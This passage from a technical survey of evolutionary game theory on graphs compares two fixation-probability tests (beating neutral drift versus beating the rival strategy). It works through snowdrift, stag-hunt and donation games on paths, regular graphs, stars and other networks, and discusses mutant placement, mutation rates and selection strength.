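Three lineages never finish merging before any given pair of them has merged, and sometimes they finish later. Both differences are therefore positive on a graph with at least three vertices, so κ lies between 0 and the smaller of 1 and σ. This makes all four weights in the neutral test positive, so to first order, raising a or b always increases ρ_A and raising c or d always decreases it.

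These limits can make the three-lineage calculation unnecessary. The two tests can give different answers only when M lies between −κ|Δ| and κ|Δ|. If M is at least |Δ|, then ρ_A > 1/N > ρ_B whatever the exact value of κ, and if M is at most −|Δ|, then ρ_A < 1/N < ρ_B. When σ is below 1, σ|Δ| can replace |Δ| in these conditions. The exact value of κ is needed only for games closer to the relative threshold.

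### Checking the neutral test on the path of four

The pair times found earlier for the path give η₁ = 53/42, η₂ = 16/21 and η₃ = 61/42, so K = 4/7 and σ = 5/3. Finding m only requires following three lineages until any two of them meet. By symmetry there are two cases, since the three vertices are either consecutive (1, 2 and 3) or leave a gap (1, 2 and 4).

From 1, 2 and 3, the only jump that does not cause a meeting is from 3 to 4. The lineage at 3 makes the next jump with probability 1/3 and goes to 4 half the time, so

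m₁₂₃ = 1/3 + m₁₂₄/6.

From 1, 2 and 4, two jumps avoid a meeting. If the lineage at 2 moves to 3, the positions become 1, 3 and 4, which is the mirror image of the present case. If the lineage at 4 moves to 3, its only option, the three are consecutive. Hence

m₁₂₄ = 1/3 + m₁₂₄/6 + m₁₂₃/3.

The solutions are m₁₂₃ = 3/7 and m₁₂₄ = 4/7. The walk that defines the average must then supply the weights.

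| Starting vertices | Probability | Mean time to first meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Three consecutive vertices | 1/4 | 3/7 |
| Three vertices with a gap | 1/12 | 4/7 |
| At least two the same | 2/3 | 0 |

The average is m = 3/28 + 1/21 = 13/84.

The published formula, which uses Λ₂, gives the same number. On a path, lineages cannot pass each other without meeting, so three lineages have all merged exactly when the outer two meet. Each three-lineage time therefore equals the pair time of the outer two, so η₁₂₃ = η₁₃, for example. Averaging the three-lineage times gives Λ₂ = 93/56, and η₁ + η₂ + η₃ − 2Λ₂ is then 13/84.

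The second coefficient is κ = 13/48, or about 0.27, and A passes the neutral test when M > 13Δ/48. For stag and hare, Δ = 3, so M would have to exceed 0.81, but it is only 1/3. Stag therefore fails the neutral test, although it passes the relative one. The slopes are −23/672 for stag and −55/672 for hare.

At δ = 0.01, the first-order formula gives fixation probabilities of 0.24966 for a lone stag hunter and 0.24918 for a lone hare hunter, while solving the full process exactly gives 0.24964 and 0.24922. Both strategies have probabilities below 0.25, and the stag hunter's is higher.

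When mutations are rare, this population therefore switches between all stag and all hare less often than it would under neutral drift. In the long run it still spends slightly more than half its time hunting stag, because hare is less likely to replace stag than stag is to replace hare.

If two stag hunters each earn a and the other payoffs stay the same, then M = (5a − 19)/3 and Δ = a − 1. Varying a produces every outcome that a coordination game allows.

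| Payoff a | Fixation probabilities compared with 1/4 |
|---|---|
| 3 to 3.41 | hare above, stag below |
| 3.41 to 3.8 | both below, hare higher |
| 3.8 to 4.34 | both below, stag higher |
| above 4.34 | stag above, hare below |

The result of the relative test changes at a = 3.8, in the middle of the range where both strategies do worse than neutral. The limit on κ alone guarantees that stag succeeds by both tests only when a is at least 8, so the exact calculation matters near the threshold.

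In the snowdrift game, the interaction term has the opposite effect. On the same path, a lone shoveller is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant when β exceeds 1.02γ, but more likely than a lone defector only when β exceeds 1.1γ. A lone defector is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant until β reaches 1.22γ. At β = 1.15γ, for instance, both have a better than neutral chance, and the shoveller's is higher.

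### A payoff that affects only one of the tests

*Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* contains a case in which the choice of test changes the conclusion about a whole mechanism. Its players move between two versions of a game, depending on what they did last time. In the snowdrift version, two players who both shovelled go on to a game with benefit β₁, and any other pair goes on to a game with a lower benefit β₂. As an approximation, the analysis replaces the changing game with a single fixed one:

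a = β₁ − γ/2, b = β₂ − γ, c = β₂ and d = 0.

The lower benefit β₂ appears in both b and c, so it cancels from b − c and has no effect on the relative test. By that test, punishing players with a poorer game when they fail to cooperate does not help cooperation. But β₂ also appears in the interaction term, Δ = β₁ + γ/2 − 2β₂, so it affects the neutral test. Lowering β₂ raises Δ, which reduces the fixation probabilities of cooperation and defection equally.

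On the path of four, the relative test requires β₁ to exceed 1.1γ whatever β₂ is. The neutral test requires β₁ to exceed 1.02γ if the two benefits are equal, and 1.16γ if β₂ is lower than β₁ by γ/2. Lowering β₂ therefore makes it harder for a lone cooperator to beat neutral drift, but to first order it doesn't change the share of time the population spends cooperating in the long run.

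## How far apart are the two tests on particular graphs?

The two tests can disagree only when M lies between −κ|Δ| and κ|Δ|, so the gap between them on a given graph depends on κ. Among the graphs in this section, κ ranges from nearly zero on a long ring to about one third in a large well-mixed population.

### Well-mixed populations and the one-third law

Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, studied a well-mixed population in which individuals reproduce with probability proportional to fitness and each offspring replaces a random individual. Under weak selection, ρ_A exceeds 1/N when

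(N − 2)a + (2N − 1)b > (N + 1)c + (2N − 4)d.

The relative test in the same population is (N − 2)a + Nb > Nc + (N − 2)d. Comparing the two tests gives κ = (N − 2)/(3N), which is one third of σ. The coalescence times in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* confirm that death-birth updating on a complete graph gives the same κ.

As N grows, the neutral test approaches the 1/3 rule from the previous section, which requires A to earn more than B when one third of the population is A. The relative test approaches a + b > c + d, which requires A to earn more than B when half the population is A.

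*The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics* (Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak, 2007) explained the fraction by counting whom players meet while a mutant's descendants spread or die out. Only steps that change the number of As matter. Under neutral drift, a process that starts with one A makes on average 2(N − j)/N such steps from the state with j As, so it makes more of them while A is rare. The table shows this calculation for a population of four. Its last four columns give how many partners of each type one player has.

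| Number of As | Average number of changes from this state | A's partners: A | A's partners: B | B's partners: A | B's partners: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

The totals are the weights in the exact condition for N = 4, which is 2a + 7b > 5c + 4d. In a large population, both types meet B twice as often as A, so one third of all partners are As. The one-third law also holds in the Wright–Fisher process, where the whole population reproduces at once.

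The relative test also includes the process that starts with one B. That process makes 2j/N changes on average from the state with j As, so it spends more time where B is rare. Adding this count to the one for the process that starts with one A gives 2 for every j. All compositions then have equal weight, and in a large population half of all partners are As.

For a coordination game in a large well-mixed population, the results depend only on x* = (d − b)/Δ, the frequency of A at which both strategies have the same payoff.

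| x* | Fixation probabilities compared with 1/N |
|---|---|
| below 1/3 | A above, B below |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | both below, A higher |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | both below, B higher |
| above 2/3 | B above, A below |

In the two middle rows, selection opposes the replacement of either strategy by the other. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues call a resident strategy evolutionarily stable in a finite population if a single mutant has lower fitness than the residents and selection opposes replacement, meaning that the mutant's fixation probability is below 1/N. By this definition, both strategies are stable when x* is between 1/3 and 2/3, and the relative test then shows which is harder to replace.

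The main example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, and a strategy that always defects. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. Over an average of n rounds, the payoffs are a = 3n, b = n − 1, c = n + 4 and d = n. The table gives the value that n must exceed for tit-for-tat to pass each test, which can be a fraction because n is an average.

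| Population size | Neutral test | Relative test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 6.75 | 5 |
| 100 | 3.08 | 2.55 |
| very large | 3 | 2.5 |

In a population of four whose games last six rounds, tit-for-tat is more likely to replace constant defection than the reverse. However, a lone tit-for-tat player is less likely to take over than a neutral mutant.

The one-third law requires selection to be weak relative to the population size N. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* notes that the weak-selection limit must be taken before the large-N limit. It also says that a similar rule probably does not hold when the population size fluctuates.

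### Large regular graphs

In the supplement to their 2006 paper, Ohtsuki and colleagues give the neutral test for large graphs on which everyone has k neighbours. Under death-birth updating, ρ_A exceeds 1/N when

(k + 1)²a + (2k² − 2k − 1)b > (k² − k + 1)c + (2k² + k − 1)d.

The relative test uses σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1), so it is (k + 1)a + (k − 1)b > (k − 1)c + (k + 1)d. Rearranging the neutral test shows how the two are related:

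3k[(k + 1)(a − d) + (k − 1)(b − c)] > (k − 2)(k + 1)Δ.

The relative test asks whether the square bracket is positive, and the neutral test whether it exceeds a multiple of Δ. In terms of κ,

κ = (k − 2)(k + 1) / (3k(k − 1)) = 1/3 − 2/(3k(k − 1)).

This is 0 for k = 2, 0.22 for k = 3 and 0.28 for k = 4, and it approaches the well-mixed value of 1/3 as k grows.

The expected change in the frequency p of A is proportional to p(1 − p) times a linear function of p, and the factor (k − 2)(k + 1)Δ is the slope of that function. A passes the neutral test if the function is positive at p = 1/3, and the relative test if it is positive at p = 1/2. The one-third law therefore holds on these graphs once local competition is included in the payoffs.

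When k = 2, the slope is zero and selection has the same strength at every frequency. The graph is then a ring, and a mutant's descendants form an unbroken row. Selection acts only at the two ends of the row, and these look the same at any length unless the row is very short or nearly fills the ring. With more neighbours, a player's surroundings depend on how common its strategy is. Ohtsuki and colleagues estimate that a neighbour of an A is also an A with probability p + (1 − p)/(k − 1). This is always 1 for k = 2, but for k = 4 it rises from about 1/3 when A is rare to 2/3 when half the population is A.

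On a finite ring the gap is small but not zero. If three lineages are separated by gaps of x, y and z steps around the ring, the first two of them to meet do so after xyz/N units of time on average. Averaging over the starting positions in the definition of m gives

κ = (3N − 8)/N².

On a ring of 100, κ is 0.029, compared with 0.327 in a well-mixed population of the same size.

For large graphs with k of 3 or more, the relative test is better supported than the neutral one. The value of σ is exact in the limit of large N, but the supplement derives the neutral condition by pair approximation, which only estimates the triples that the neutral test depends on. For k = 2, where this derivation fails, a separate exact calculation gives the same condition.

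### The snowdrift game

In the snowdrift game, Δ = −(β − γ/2) and M = σ(β − γ/2) − γ. Substituting these into the tests gives three thresholds:

- Cooperation beats defection when β/γ > 1/2 + 1/σ.
- A lone cooperator beats neutral drift when β/γ > 1/2 + 1/(σ + κ).
- A lone defector beats neutral drift when β/γ < 1/2 + 1/(σ − κ).

Here "beats neutral drift" means having a fixation probability above 1/N, and "beats defection" means having a higher fixation probability than a lone defector. The table gives β/γ for large regular graphs under death-birth updating.

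| Neighbours | Lone cooperator beats neutral drift above | Cooperation beats defection above | Lone defector beats neutral drift below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 8 | 1.12 | 1.28 | 1.54 |
| everyone | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

Between the first two thresholds, a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant, but a lone defector is even more likely to. This happens with four neighbours at β = 1.05γ, for example, and in a well-mixed population for all β between 1.25γ and 1.50γ. A biologist who used only the neutral test would report that selection favours cooperation, even though, with rare and unbiased mutation, the population consists of defectors most of the time.

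A threshold below 1 for β/γ is always met in the snowdrift game, which requires β to be greater than γ. If β is less than γ, a driver who shovels alone does worse than one who waits while the other driver also waits, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Spatial Evolutionary Games with small selection coefficients* (2014) likewise notes that the two strategies have a mixed equilibrium only if the benefit exceeds the cost. Cooperation therefore passes both tests in every snowdrift game on large graphs where each individual has two or three neighbours. With three neighbours, a lone defector can still be more likely to take over than a neutral mutant when β is only slightly greater than γ.

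The same paper gives a biological example of the game. Yeast cells must break down sucrose before they can grow on it, but most of the resulting sugar diffuses away to other cells. A cell that breaks down sucrose benefits even among cheats, as a lone shoveller does, and a cell surrounded by cooperators can benefit without doing the work.

### Stag and hare

For the stag and hare payoffs (4, 0, 3 and 2), M = 2σ − 3 and Δ = 3, so the neutral test is harder than the relative test for both strategies. On a large graph where each node has four neighbours, stag passes the relative test by 20 to 19. It fails the neutral test, which requires 25 × 4 = 100 to exceed 13 × 3 + 35 × 2 = 109. Hare also fails its own neutral test, which requires 119 to exceed 140.

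| Neighbours | M | κΔ | Fixation probabilities compared with 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0 | stag above, hare below |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 | stag above, hare below |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.83 | both below, stag higher |
| 5 | 0 | 0.90 | both below, equal |
| 6 | −0.20 | 0.93 | both below, hare higher |
| everyone | −1 | 1 | stag below, hare equal to 1/N |

The relative test alone suggests that stag becomes less successful than hare once players have more than five neighbours. Under the neutral test, lone stag hunters already do worse than neutral mutants when players have four neighbours. Lone hare hunters do not do better than neutral mutants on any of these graphs. In the well-mixed limit, x* is exactly 2/3, which puts hare on the boundary of the neutral test.

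### Other update rules

Under birth-death updating, Ohtsuki and colleagues find that the neutral test on a large regular graph is

(k + 1)a + (2k − 1)b > (k + 1)c + (2k − 1)d.

Here σ = 1 for every k, so the number of neighbours affects only the neutral test, through κ = (k − 2)/(3k). In the snowdrift game, cooperation beats defection when β/γ exceeds 1.5 on all of these graphs. A lone cooperator beats neutral drift when β/γ exceeds 1.5 on a ring, 1.40 with three neighbours, 1.36 with four and 1.25 in the well-mixed limit. Having fewer neighbours makes the neutral test harder for cooperators under this rule but easier under death-birth updating.

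Imitation updating gives σ = (k + 3)/(k + 1) and κ = (k − 2)(k + 3)/(3k(k + 1)). With four neighbours, the snowdrift thresholds are 1.11 for the neutral test and 1.21 for the relative test. Under all three rules, κ has a factor of k − 2, so the two tests agree on a large ring, where k = 2.

### Graphs with unequal numbers of neighbours

*Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* gives exact neutral thresholds for the snowdrift game on several irregular graphs under death-birth updating. The relative thresholds in the next table follow from σ, which has a simple value for large graphs of each type.

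| Large graph | σ | κ | Lone cooperator beats neutral drift above | Cooperation beats defection above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 1 | 1/3 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| Ceiling fan | 9/7 | 0.31 | 1.13 | 1.28 |
| Two stars joined at the hubs | 7/3 | 2/9 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

A large star gives the same results as a large well-mixed population on both tests, even though the individual at the centre neighbours everyone else and the others neighbour only the centre. On the joined stars, both thresholds are below 1, so cooperation passes both tests in every snowdrift game. The tests disagree on this graph only when β is between 0.89γ and 0.93γ, and those games are Prisoner's Dilemmas.

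Graphs with the same σ give the same relative result for every game, but they can have different neutral thresholds. Every star has σ = 1, but with n leaves its κ is (2n − 1)/(6n). The smallest star is the three-vertex line, where κ is 1/4 and a lone shoveller beats neutral drift when β/γ exceeds 1.3. On a large star the threshold is 1.25.

The paper also simulates the game on a scale-free graph, grown by adding individuals that each linked to three existing ones, with a preference for well-connected partners. With δ = 0.01 and ten million runs per estimate, the fixation probability of a lone shoveller passed 1/N close to the predicted benefit-to-cost ratio of about 1.15. The critical ratio for the donation game on this kind of graph is 9.92, which makes σ about 1.22 and the relative threshold for the snowdrift game about 1.32. Between 1.15 and 1.32, a lone shoveller is more likely to reach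 fixation than a neutral mutant but less likely than a lone defector.

### When the players' behaviour changes the game

The gap between the two tests can change size or direction when the game depends on what players do. In the model from the previous section, two cooperators next play a game with benefit β₁, and any other pair next plays one with a lower benefit β₂. The next table shows the values of β₁/γ above which cooperation passes each test, first with a fixed game (β₁ = β₂) and then with β₁ − β₂ = γ. The study gives the neutral values, and the relative ones follow from its formulas.

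| Graph and game | Neutral test, fixed game | Neutral test, changing game | Relative test, fixed game | Relative test, changing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling fan, donation | 8.0 | 5.6 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| Joined stars, donation | 2.5 | 1.92 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Ceiling fan, snowdrift | 1.13 | 1.52 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Joined stars, snowdrift | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

In the donation game, the change of game makes it easier for cooperation to pass each test. It also gives the tests different thresholds, because the effective payoffs are no longer additive. Their interaction term, β₁ − β₂, is positive, so the neutral test is harder to pass. In a large well-mixed population, cooperation cannot pass either test without the change. With it, cooperation passes the relative test if β₁ − β₂ exceeds 2γ and the neutral test if β₁ − β₂ exceeds 3γ.

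The change of game affects only the neutral threshold in the snowdrift game, for the reason given in the previous section, so the paper's conclusion that game transitions hinder cooperation in that game applies only to the neutral test. The paper's simulations of the relative test on a social network of 62 bottlenose dolphins support this. The change of game lowered the relative threshold in the donation game but had no effect in the snowdrift game.

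The order of the two thresholds reverses because the effective game is no longer a snowdrift game. Suppose β₁ = 1.4γ and β₂ = 0.4γ. The payoffs are then a = 0.9γ, b = −0.6γ, c = 0.4γ and d = 0, so each strategy is the better reply to itself and the game is a coordination game. On the ceiling fan, cooperation beats defection with these payoffs, but a lone cooperator has less chance of taking over than a neutral mutant. The two thresholds cross when β₁ − β₂ equals γ/(2σ), or about 0.39γ on this graph, and the neutral test is harder to pass above that value.

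On the scale-free graph, the simulated difference between the benefits was 0.6γ, above the crossing point of about 0.41γ. The formula gives a neutral threshold of about 1.39, above the unchanged relative threshold of 1.32.

### When the game changes by itself

A game can also change for reasons unrelated to the players' behaviour, such as the weather or the season. The same study considers encounters that are donation games with probability q and snowdrift games otherwise. On a large star, no benefit is high enough for cooperation to succeed in the donation game alone. If the two games are mixed, a lone cooperator beats neutral drift when

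β/γ > (5 + q) / (4(1 − q)),

and with σ = 1 cooperation beats defection when

β/γ > (3 + q) / (2(1 − q)).

The thresholds are 2.75 and 3.5 if half the encounters are snowdrift games, and 14.75 and 19.5 if only one in ten is. Cooperation is therefore possible by both tests even with few snowdrift encounters, but the benefit has to be very large, and the tests disagree over a wider range.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations* (Pi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proves a separate theorem for each test. Individuals on a large regular graph play a game with each neighbour, and the game switches at random times, regardless of what the players do. In every game, two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 1 + G, where G is the gain from exploitation, and the cooperator earns −L, where L is the loss from being exploited.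 Either G or L can be negative. Under weak selection, only the averages of G and L over the games matter.

Their first theorem gives the condition for ρ_A > 1/N, where A is cooperation:

3k > (2k² − 2k − 1)L + (k² − k + 1)G.

The second gives the condition for ρ_A > ρ_B:

L + G < 2/(k − 1).

For a single fixed game, these are the two conditions for regular graphs given earlier. For the donation game, both reduce to β/γ > k. Pi and colleagues derived both conditions by pair approximation and report that simulations agreed closely with them. They stress that passing the first test does not imply passing the second. The relative test weights L and G equally, while the neutral test weights L nearly twice as much as G when k is large. The interaction term is L − G.

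Mixing two games can change the result of the neutral test without affecting the relative one. Suppose everyone has four neighbours, and each pair sometimes plays a snowdrift game with G = 0.9 and L = −0.3 and sometimes a stag hunt with G = −0.3 and L = 0.9. In both games L + G is 0.6, which is below the limit of 2/3, so cooperation beats defection in the relative test for any mixture. The result of the neutral test depends on how often they play the snowdrift game.

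| Share of snowdrift games | Fixation probabilities compared with 1/N |
|---|---|
| below 40% | both below, cooperation higher |
| 40% to 60% | cooperation above, defection below |
| above 60% | both above, cooperation higher |

Pi and colleagues also looked for the mixture that makes cooperators increase fastest, and found that the best choice can depend on how common cooperators already are. In this example, the snowdrift game is better for cooperators while they are in the minority, because it rewards a cooperator among defectors and so helps a lone mutant to spread. Once they are in the majority, the stag hunt is better, because it rewards cooperators for meeting each other, which helps only when there are enough of them.

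## Does the answer depend on where mutants arise, how often they arise and how strong selection is?

The fixation probabilities so far are for a single mutant that arises at a uniformly random vertex, with no further mutation and, in most cases, weak selection. Changing any of these conditions can change which strategy succeeds.

### Where the mutant starts

R. A. Fisher introduced reproductive value in 1930 to compare how much females of different ages contribute to later generations. On a graph, the reproductive value of vertex i is the share of the distant future population expected to descend from its occupant under neutral drift. The whole population eventually descends from one individual, so this share equals the neutral fixation probability π_i of a mutant at i.

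These values can be far from 1/N. Maciejewski calculates them for a wheel, a ring of vertices all connected to a central hub. Under death-birth updating, a neutral mutant at the hub takes over with probability 1/4, however large the wheel is. With 100 vertices on the rim, a neutral mutant at one of them takes over with probability 0.0075. If a mutant at the hub of this wheel had a fixation probability of 0.2, that would be about 20 times 1/N, but selection would still be acting against it because 0.2 is below 1/4. For a mutant at a known vertex, the neutral test should therefore compare its fixation probability with π_i.

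If the vertex isn't known, the baseline is an average of the π_i, weighted by how likely a mutant is to arise at each vertex. *Fixation probability and fixation time in structured populations* (2018) distinguishes two cases. Under uniform initialization, mutants arise spontaneously and are equally likely to appear at any vertex, so the baseline is 1/N. Under temperature initialization, mutants arise during reproduction, so they are more likely to appear at vertices that offspring fill more often.

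Under death-birth updating, a random individual dies and an offspring fills its vertex. Both kinds of initialization therefore give the same result, so the thresholds for this rule in earlier sections hold for either.

Under birth-death updating, well-connected vertices receive the most offspring but have the lowest reproductive values. The temperature baseline is therefore below 1/N on every unweighted graph that is not regular. On a star with N vertices it is

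2(N − 1) / (N[(N − 1)² + 1]).

For N = 100 this is about 0.0002, a fiftieth of 1/N. Nearly all mutants arise on the hub, where offspring of the 99 leaves soon replace them.

Mutants of the two types may also arise in different places. Suppose that on the three-vertex line under death-birth updating, A mutants always appear in the centre and B mutants always at an end. Their neutral fixation probabilities are 1/2 and 1/4, so when mutation is rare, the population is all A two thirds of the time even without selection. For such cases, *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* defines A as favoured if selection raises ρ_A/ρ_B above its neutral value, which is 2 in this example.

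### Four measures of success

Tarnita and Taylor (2014), in *Measures of Relative Fitness of Social Behaviors in Finite Structured Population Models*, compared four ways of deciding whether selection favours A. They allowed biased mutation, in which a mutant offspring is an A with probability p.

1. **Fixation:** ρ_A exceeds ρ_B, with each averaged over the places where mutants actually arise.
2. **Long-run frequency:** the average frequency of A exceeds p, its value without selection.
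3. **Long-run selective change:** selection raises the frequency of A in an average step of the process.
4. **Neutral selective change:** selection raises the frequency of A, weighted by reproductive value, in an average step, with the average taken over the states that neutral drift produces. For additive games this is equivalent to a positive inclusive fitness effect.

When mutation is rare, the first three measures agree on any graph and at any strength of selection, provided all-A and all-B populations produce offspring at the same total rate. To see why the second and third agree, let P be the fraction of time the population spends as all A. Mutation removes As at a rate proportional to (1 − p)P and adds them at a rate proportional to p(1 − P), so the net loss is proportional to P − p. In the long run, selection must balance this loss, so it raises the frequency of A on average exactly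 when P exceeds p.

The neutral selective change is much easier to calculate than the other measures, and under weak selection it agrees with them if the graph looks the same from every vertex. On other graphs it can disagree, because it leaves out how payoffs affect where new mutants appear. This omission is why inclusive fitness gave the wrong spite threshold for the three-vertex line discussed earlier. Tarnita and Taylor add a correction term, which is zero under death-birth updating because deaths are equally likely at every vertex.

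They work out the correction for that line, with birth-death updating and summed payoffs. Under neutral drift, a mutant appears in the centre with probability 2/3 and at each end with probability 1/6. In a population of donors with β > γ, the individual in the centre has two partners and earns twice as much as those at the ends. It therefore reproduces more often, which puts more defector mutants at the ends, where reproductive value is twice as high. The inclusive fitness effect leaves this out and is proportional to −11β − 21γ. Subtracting the correction, which is proportional to β − γ, gives −12β − 20γ. The result agrees with the fixation measure, by which A is favoured over B when

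a + 4b > 4c + d.

This is the structure coefficient condition with σ = 1/4, so selection favours spite if the harm exceeds 5/3 of the cost.

### Placement can change σ

The value 1/4 applies to mutants that arise during reproduction. By Maciejewski's fixation probabilities for the same line, update rule and summed payoffs, a spiteful mutant that starts at an end is more likely to fix than a neutral mutant there if the harm exceeds 7/3 times the cost. For a mutant that starts in the centre, the harm must exceed 18/7 times the cost. Averaging the fixation probabilities over the three vertices gives a threshold of 12/5, so σ is 7/17 for uniform initialization.

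The difference matters for a stag hunt in which a hare hunter always earns 1, two stag hunters earn 4 each and a lone stag hunter earns nothing. Selection favors stag over hare if σ exceeds 1/3. Stag therefore has a higher fixation probability than hare if mutants appear uniformly, but a lower one if they appear during reproduction. The long-run frequency of each strategy depends on how mutants actually appear.

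With summed payoffs, temperature initialization also creates a problem for the neutral test. If all four payoffs are 1, A and B are the same strategy, but the centre still earns twice as much as the ends. This changes both where a mutant is likely to arise and its chance of fixing from each vertex. The fixation probability becomes 4/15 + 28δ/225 to first order, so A and B both exceed the baseline at δ = 0. A better baseline is the fixation probability of a mutant that earns what a resident would earn in its place. The relative test doesn't have this problem, because the shift is the same for A and B.

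### Evaluating σ when mutation is common

When mutation is common, the measure of success is the average frequency ⟨x⟩. McAvoy and Wakeley calculate the first-order effect of selection on ⟨x⟩ from three properties of the population under neutral drift.

- **Mutation-weighted reproductive value.** Trace a random individual's ancestry back until the first mutation, and find the probability that this mutation occurred at vertex i. Dividing by the probability that i's occupant dies in one step gives i's weight. As u approaches zero, the weights become proportional to ordinary reproductive values.
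- **Identity by state.** Let φ_ij be the probability that individuals i and j have the same strategy, whether or not they inherited it from a common ancestor.
- **Marginal effects on replacement.** For every trio of vertices, find how much a small rise in k's reproductive rate changes the probability that j's offspring replaces i.

The effect of selection is a sum over the vertices where a replacement can happen. Each term compares how the payoffs affect the arrival of an A at that vertex with how they affect the loss of one, and is weighted by the vertex's mutation-weighted reproductive value.

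Under death-birth updating, the identity probabilities for two different vertices satisfy

φ_ij = u/2 + ((1 − u)/2) Σ_k (p_ik φ_kj + p_jk φ_ik).

The first term covers a mutation in the more recent of the two births, after which the pair matches half the time. The second term covers inheritance without mutation from a neighbour.

The calculation needs only the probabilities that pairs of individuals have matching strategies, even for games with a nonzero Δ. Among three individuals with two possible strategies, either all three pairs match or exactly one does, so the three pair probabilities add up to 1 plus twice the probability that all three individuals match. Mutation and neutral drift are symmetric between A and B, so the probability that all three are A is half the probability that all three match. The neutral test starts from a lone A, so it lacks this symmetry and requires probabilities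 for triples.

On the path of four vertices, competition for a vacancy happens only at the two inner vertices, which are mirror images of each other. Their weights are equal and cancel out. Solving for the identity probabilities then gives

r = 4/(1 − u) and σ = (5 − u)/(3 + u).

| Mutation probability u | Critical ratio r | σ | More common in the stag and hare game |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 4 | 1.67 | stag |
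| 0.1 | 4.44 | 1.58 | stag |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.50 | equal to first order |
| 0.5 | 8 | 1.29 | hare |

Mutation breaks up clusters of players with the same strategy, so σ falls towards 1. Stag has the advantage only while σ is above 1.5, which is no longer the case once a fifth of offspring choose their strategy at random. Allen et al. (2012) likewise found that cooperation on graphs becomes harder as the mutation rate rises. They note that mutation between cooperation and defection may be rare in genetic evolution, but that people who learn from each other may often try new strategies.

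McAvoy and Wakeley found that raising the mutation rate reverses the direction of selection on a network of 50 individuals with a few highly connected hubs. A producer incurs a fixed cost of 1 to make a good worth 0.9 and divides it equally among its neighbours. (A player's earnings from a partner then depend on both players' positions, so a single σ does not cover this case.) When mutation is rare, selection favours production, although the cost exceeds the value of the good. A producer at a hub fills the neighbouring vertices with its own offspring and receives a large share of what each of them makes, but incurs only one cost. When mutation is frequent, many of those offspring are non-producers, and selection slightly disfavours production.

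In some of their examples, raising the mutation rate u made producers less common when u was small but more common when it was larger. Simulations at δ = 0.05 agreed with the calculated effects.

### Games that keep both strategies present

Fixation probabilities describe the long run only when mutation is rare. *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* uses the condition that the mutation rate is far below 1/N², which is 0.0001 for a population of 100.

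Coexistence games, such as the snowdrift game, are much more demanding. Each strategy is the better reply to the other, which makes Δ negative. In a large well-mixed population with β = 1.5γ, selection pushes the frequency of shovellers towards one half from either side. A new mutant therefore tends to spread at first, but selection then opposes its takeover.

Unless selection is very weak, the time until one strategy disappears grows exponentially with the population size. *How small are small mutation rates?* (2012) analysed the error in the rare-mutation approximation and found that coexistence games need a far stricter limit on the mutation rate than other games. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) gives this limit as order e^(−N)/√N. For N = 10 that is about 0.00001, and for N = 100 it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so no real population of 100 could meet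 it.

Above the limit, fixation probabilities are still well defined, but new mutations nearly always interrupt a takeover before it is complete. Both strategies may pass the neutral test, as they do in this snowdrift game, even though neither ever takes over in practice. The average frequency is still meaningful, but it can be the same for a population that is always half A and one that alternates between all A and all B.

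A negative Δ does not imply coexistence, since one strategy may still be the better reply to both strategies. If δ is small enough for a given N, mixed populations last about as long as they do under neutral drift, so the ordinary limit on mutation applies.

### How far weak-selection results extend

Allen and colleagues simulated the donation game with δ = 0.025 and a cost of 1, so that cooperating lowers the reproductive rate by 2.5% of its baseline. They chose this value because experiments had measured a reduction of that size for a cooperative behaviour in yeast. On graphs of 100 vertices from four random-graph models, cooperators' fixation probability rose above 1/N near the benefit-to-cost ratio that the coalescence method predicts. These simulations support the method for additive payoffs, but the two tests agree in this game, so the simulations can't distinguish between them.

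At arbitrary strengths of selection, the hardness result from the first section makes a comparable method unlikely. Rasmus Ibsen-Jensen, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Martin Nowak proved that result in 2015, but it does not rule out exact answers for particular graphs. On the three-vertex line under death-birth updating, for instance, let p_A be the probability that a lone A at one end wins the contest for the centre, and p_B the same for a lone B. Solving the process exactly gives

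ρ_A = (2 + 8p_A) / (9(1 + p_A + p_B)) and ρ_B = (2 + 8p_B) / (9(1 + p_A + p_B)).

A therefore passes the relative test when p_A > p_B. With reproductive rates of 1 + δf, this means

(a + b − c − d) + δ(ab − cd) > 0.

The first bracket is the structure coefficient condition with σ = 1. If it is zero, the theorem does not determine which strategy is favored, and the result depends on the sign of ab − cd. In that case a + b = c + d, so the strategy with the more even payoffs has the larger product and wins. For example, if two stag hunters earn 5 each and the other payoffs are still 0, 3 and 2, the two strategies tie to first order, but hare wins at every positive δ because ab − cd = −6.

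If the first-order term is small but not zero, its sign predicts which strategy has the higher fixation probability only for a limited range of δ. With a = 5.1, the condition becomes 0.1 − 6δ > 0, so stag has the higher fixation probability only when δ is below 1/60. At δ = 0.025, the value Allen and colleagues used in their simulations, hare has the higher fixation probability.

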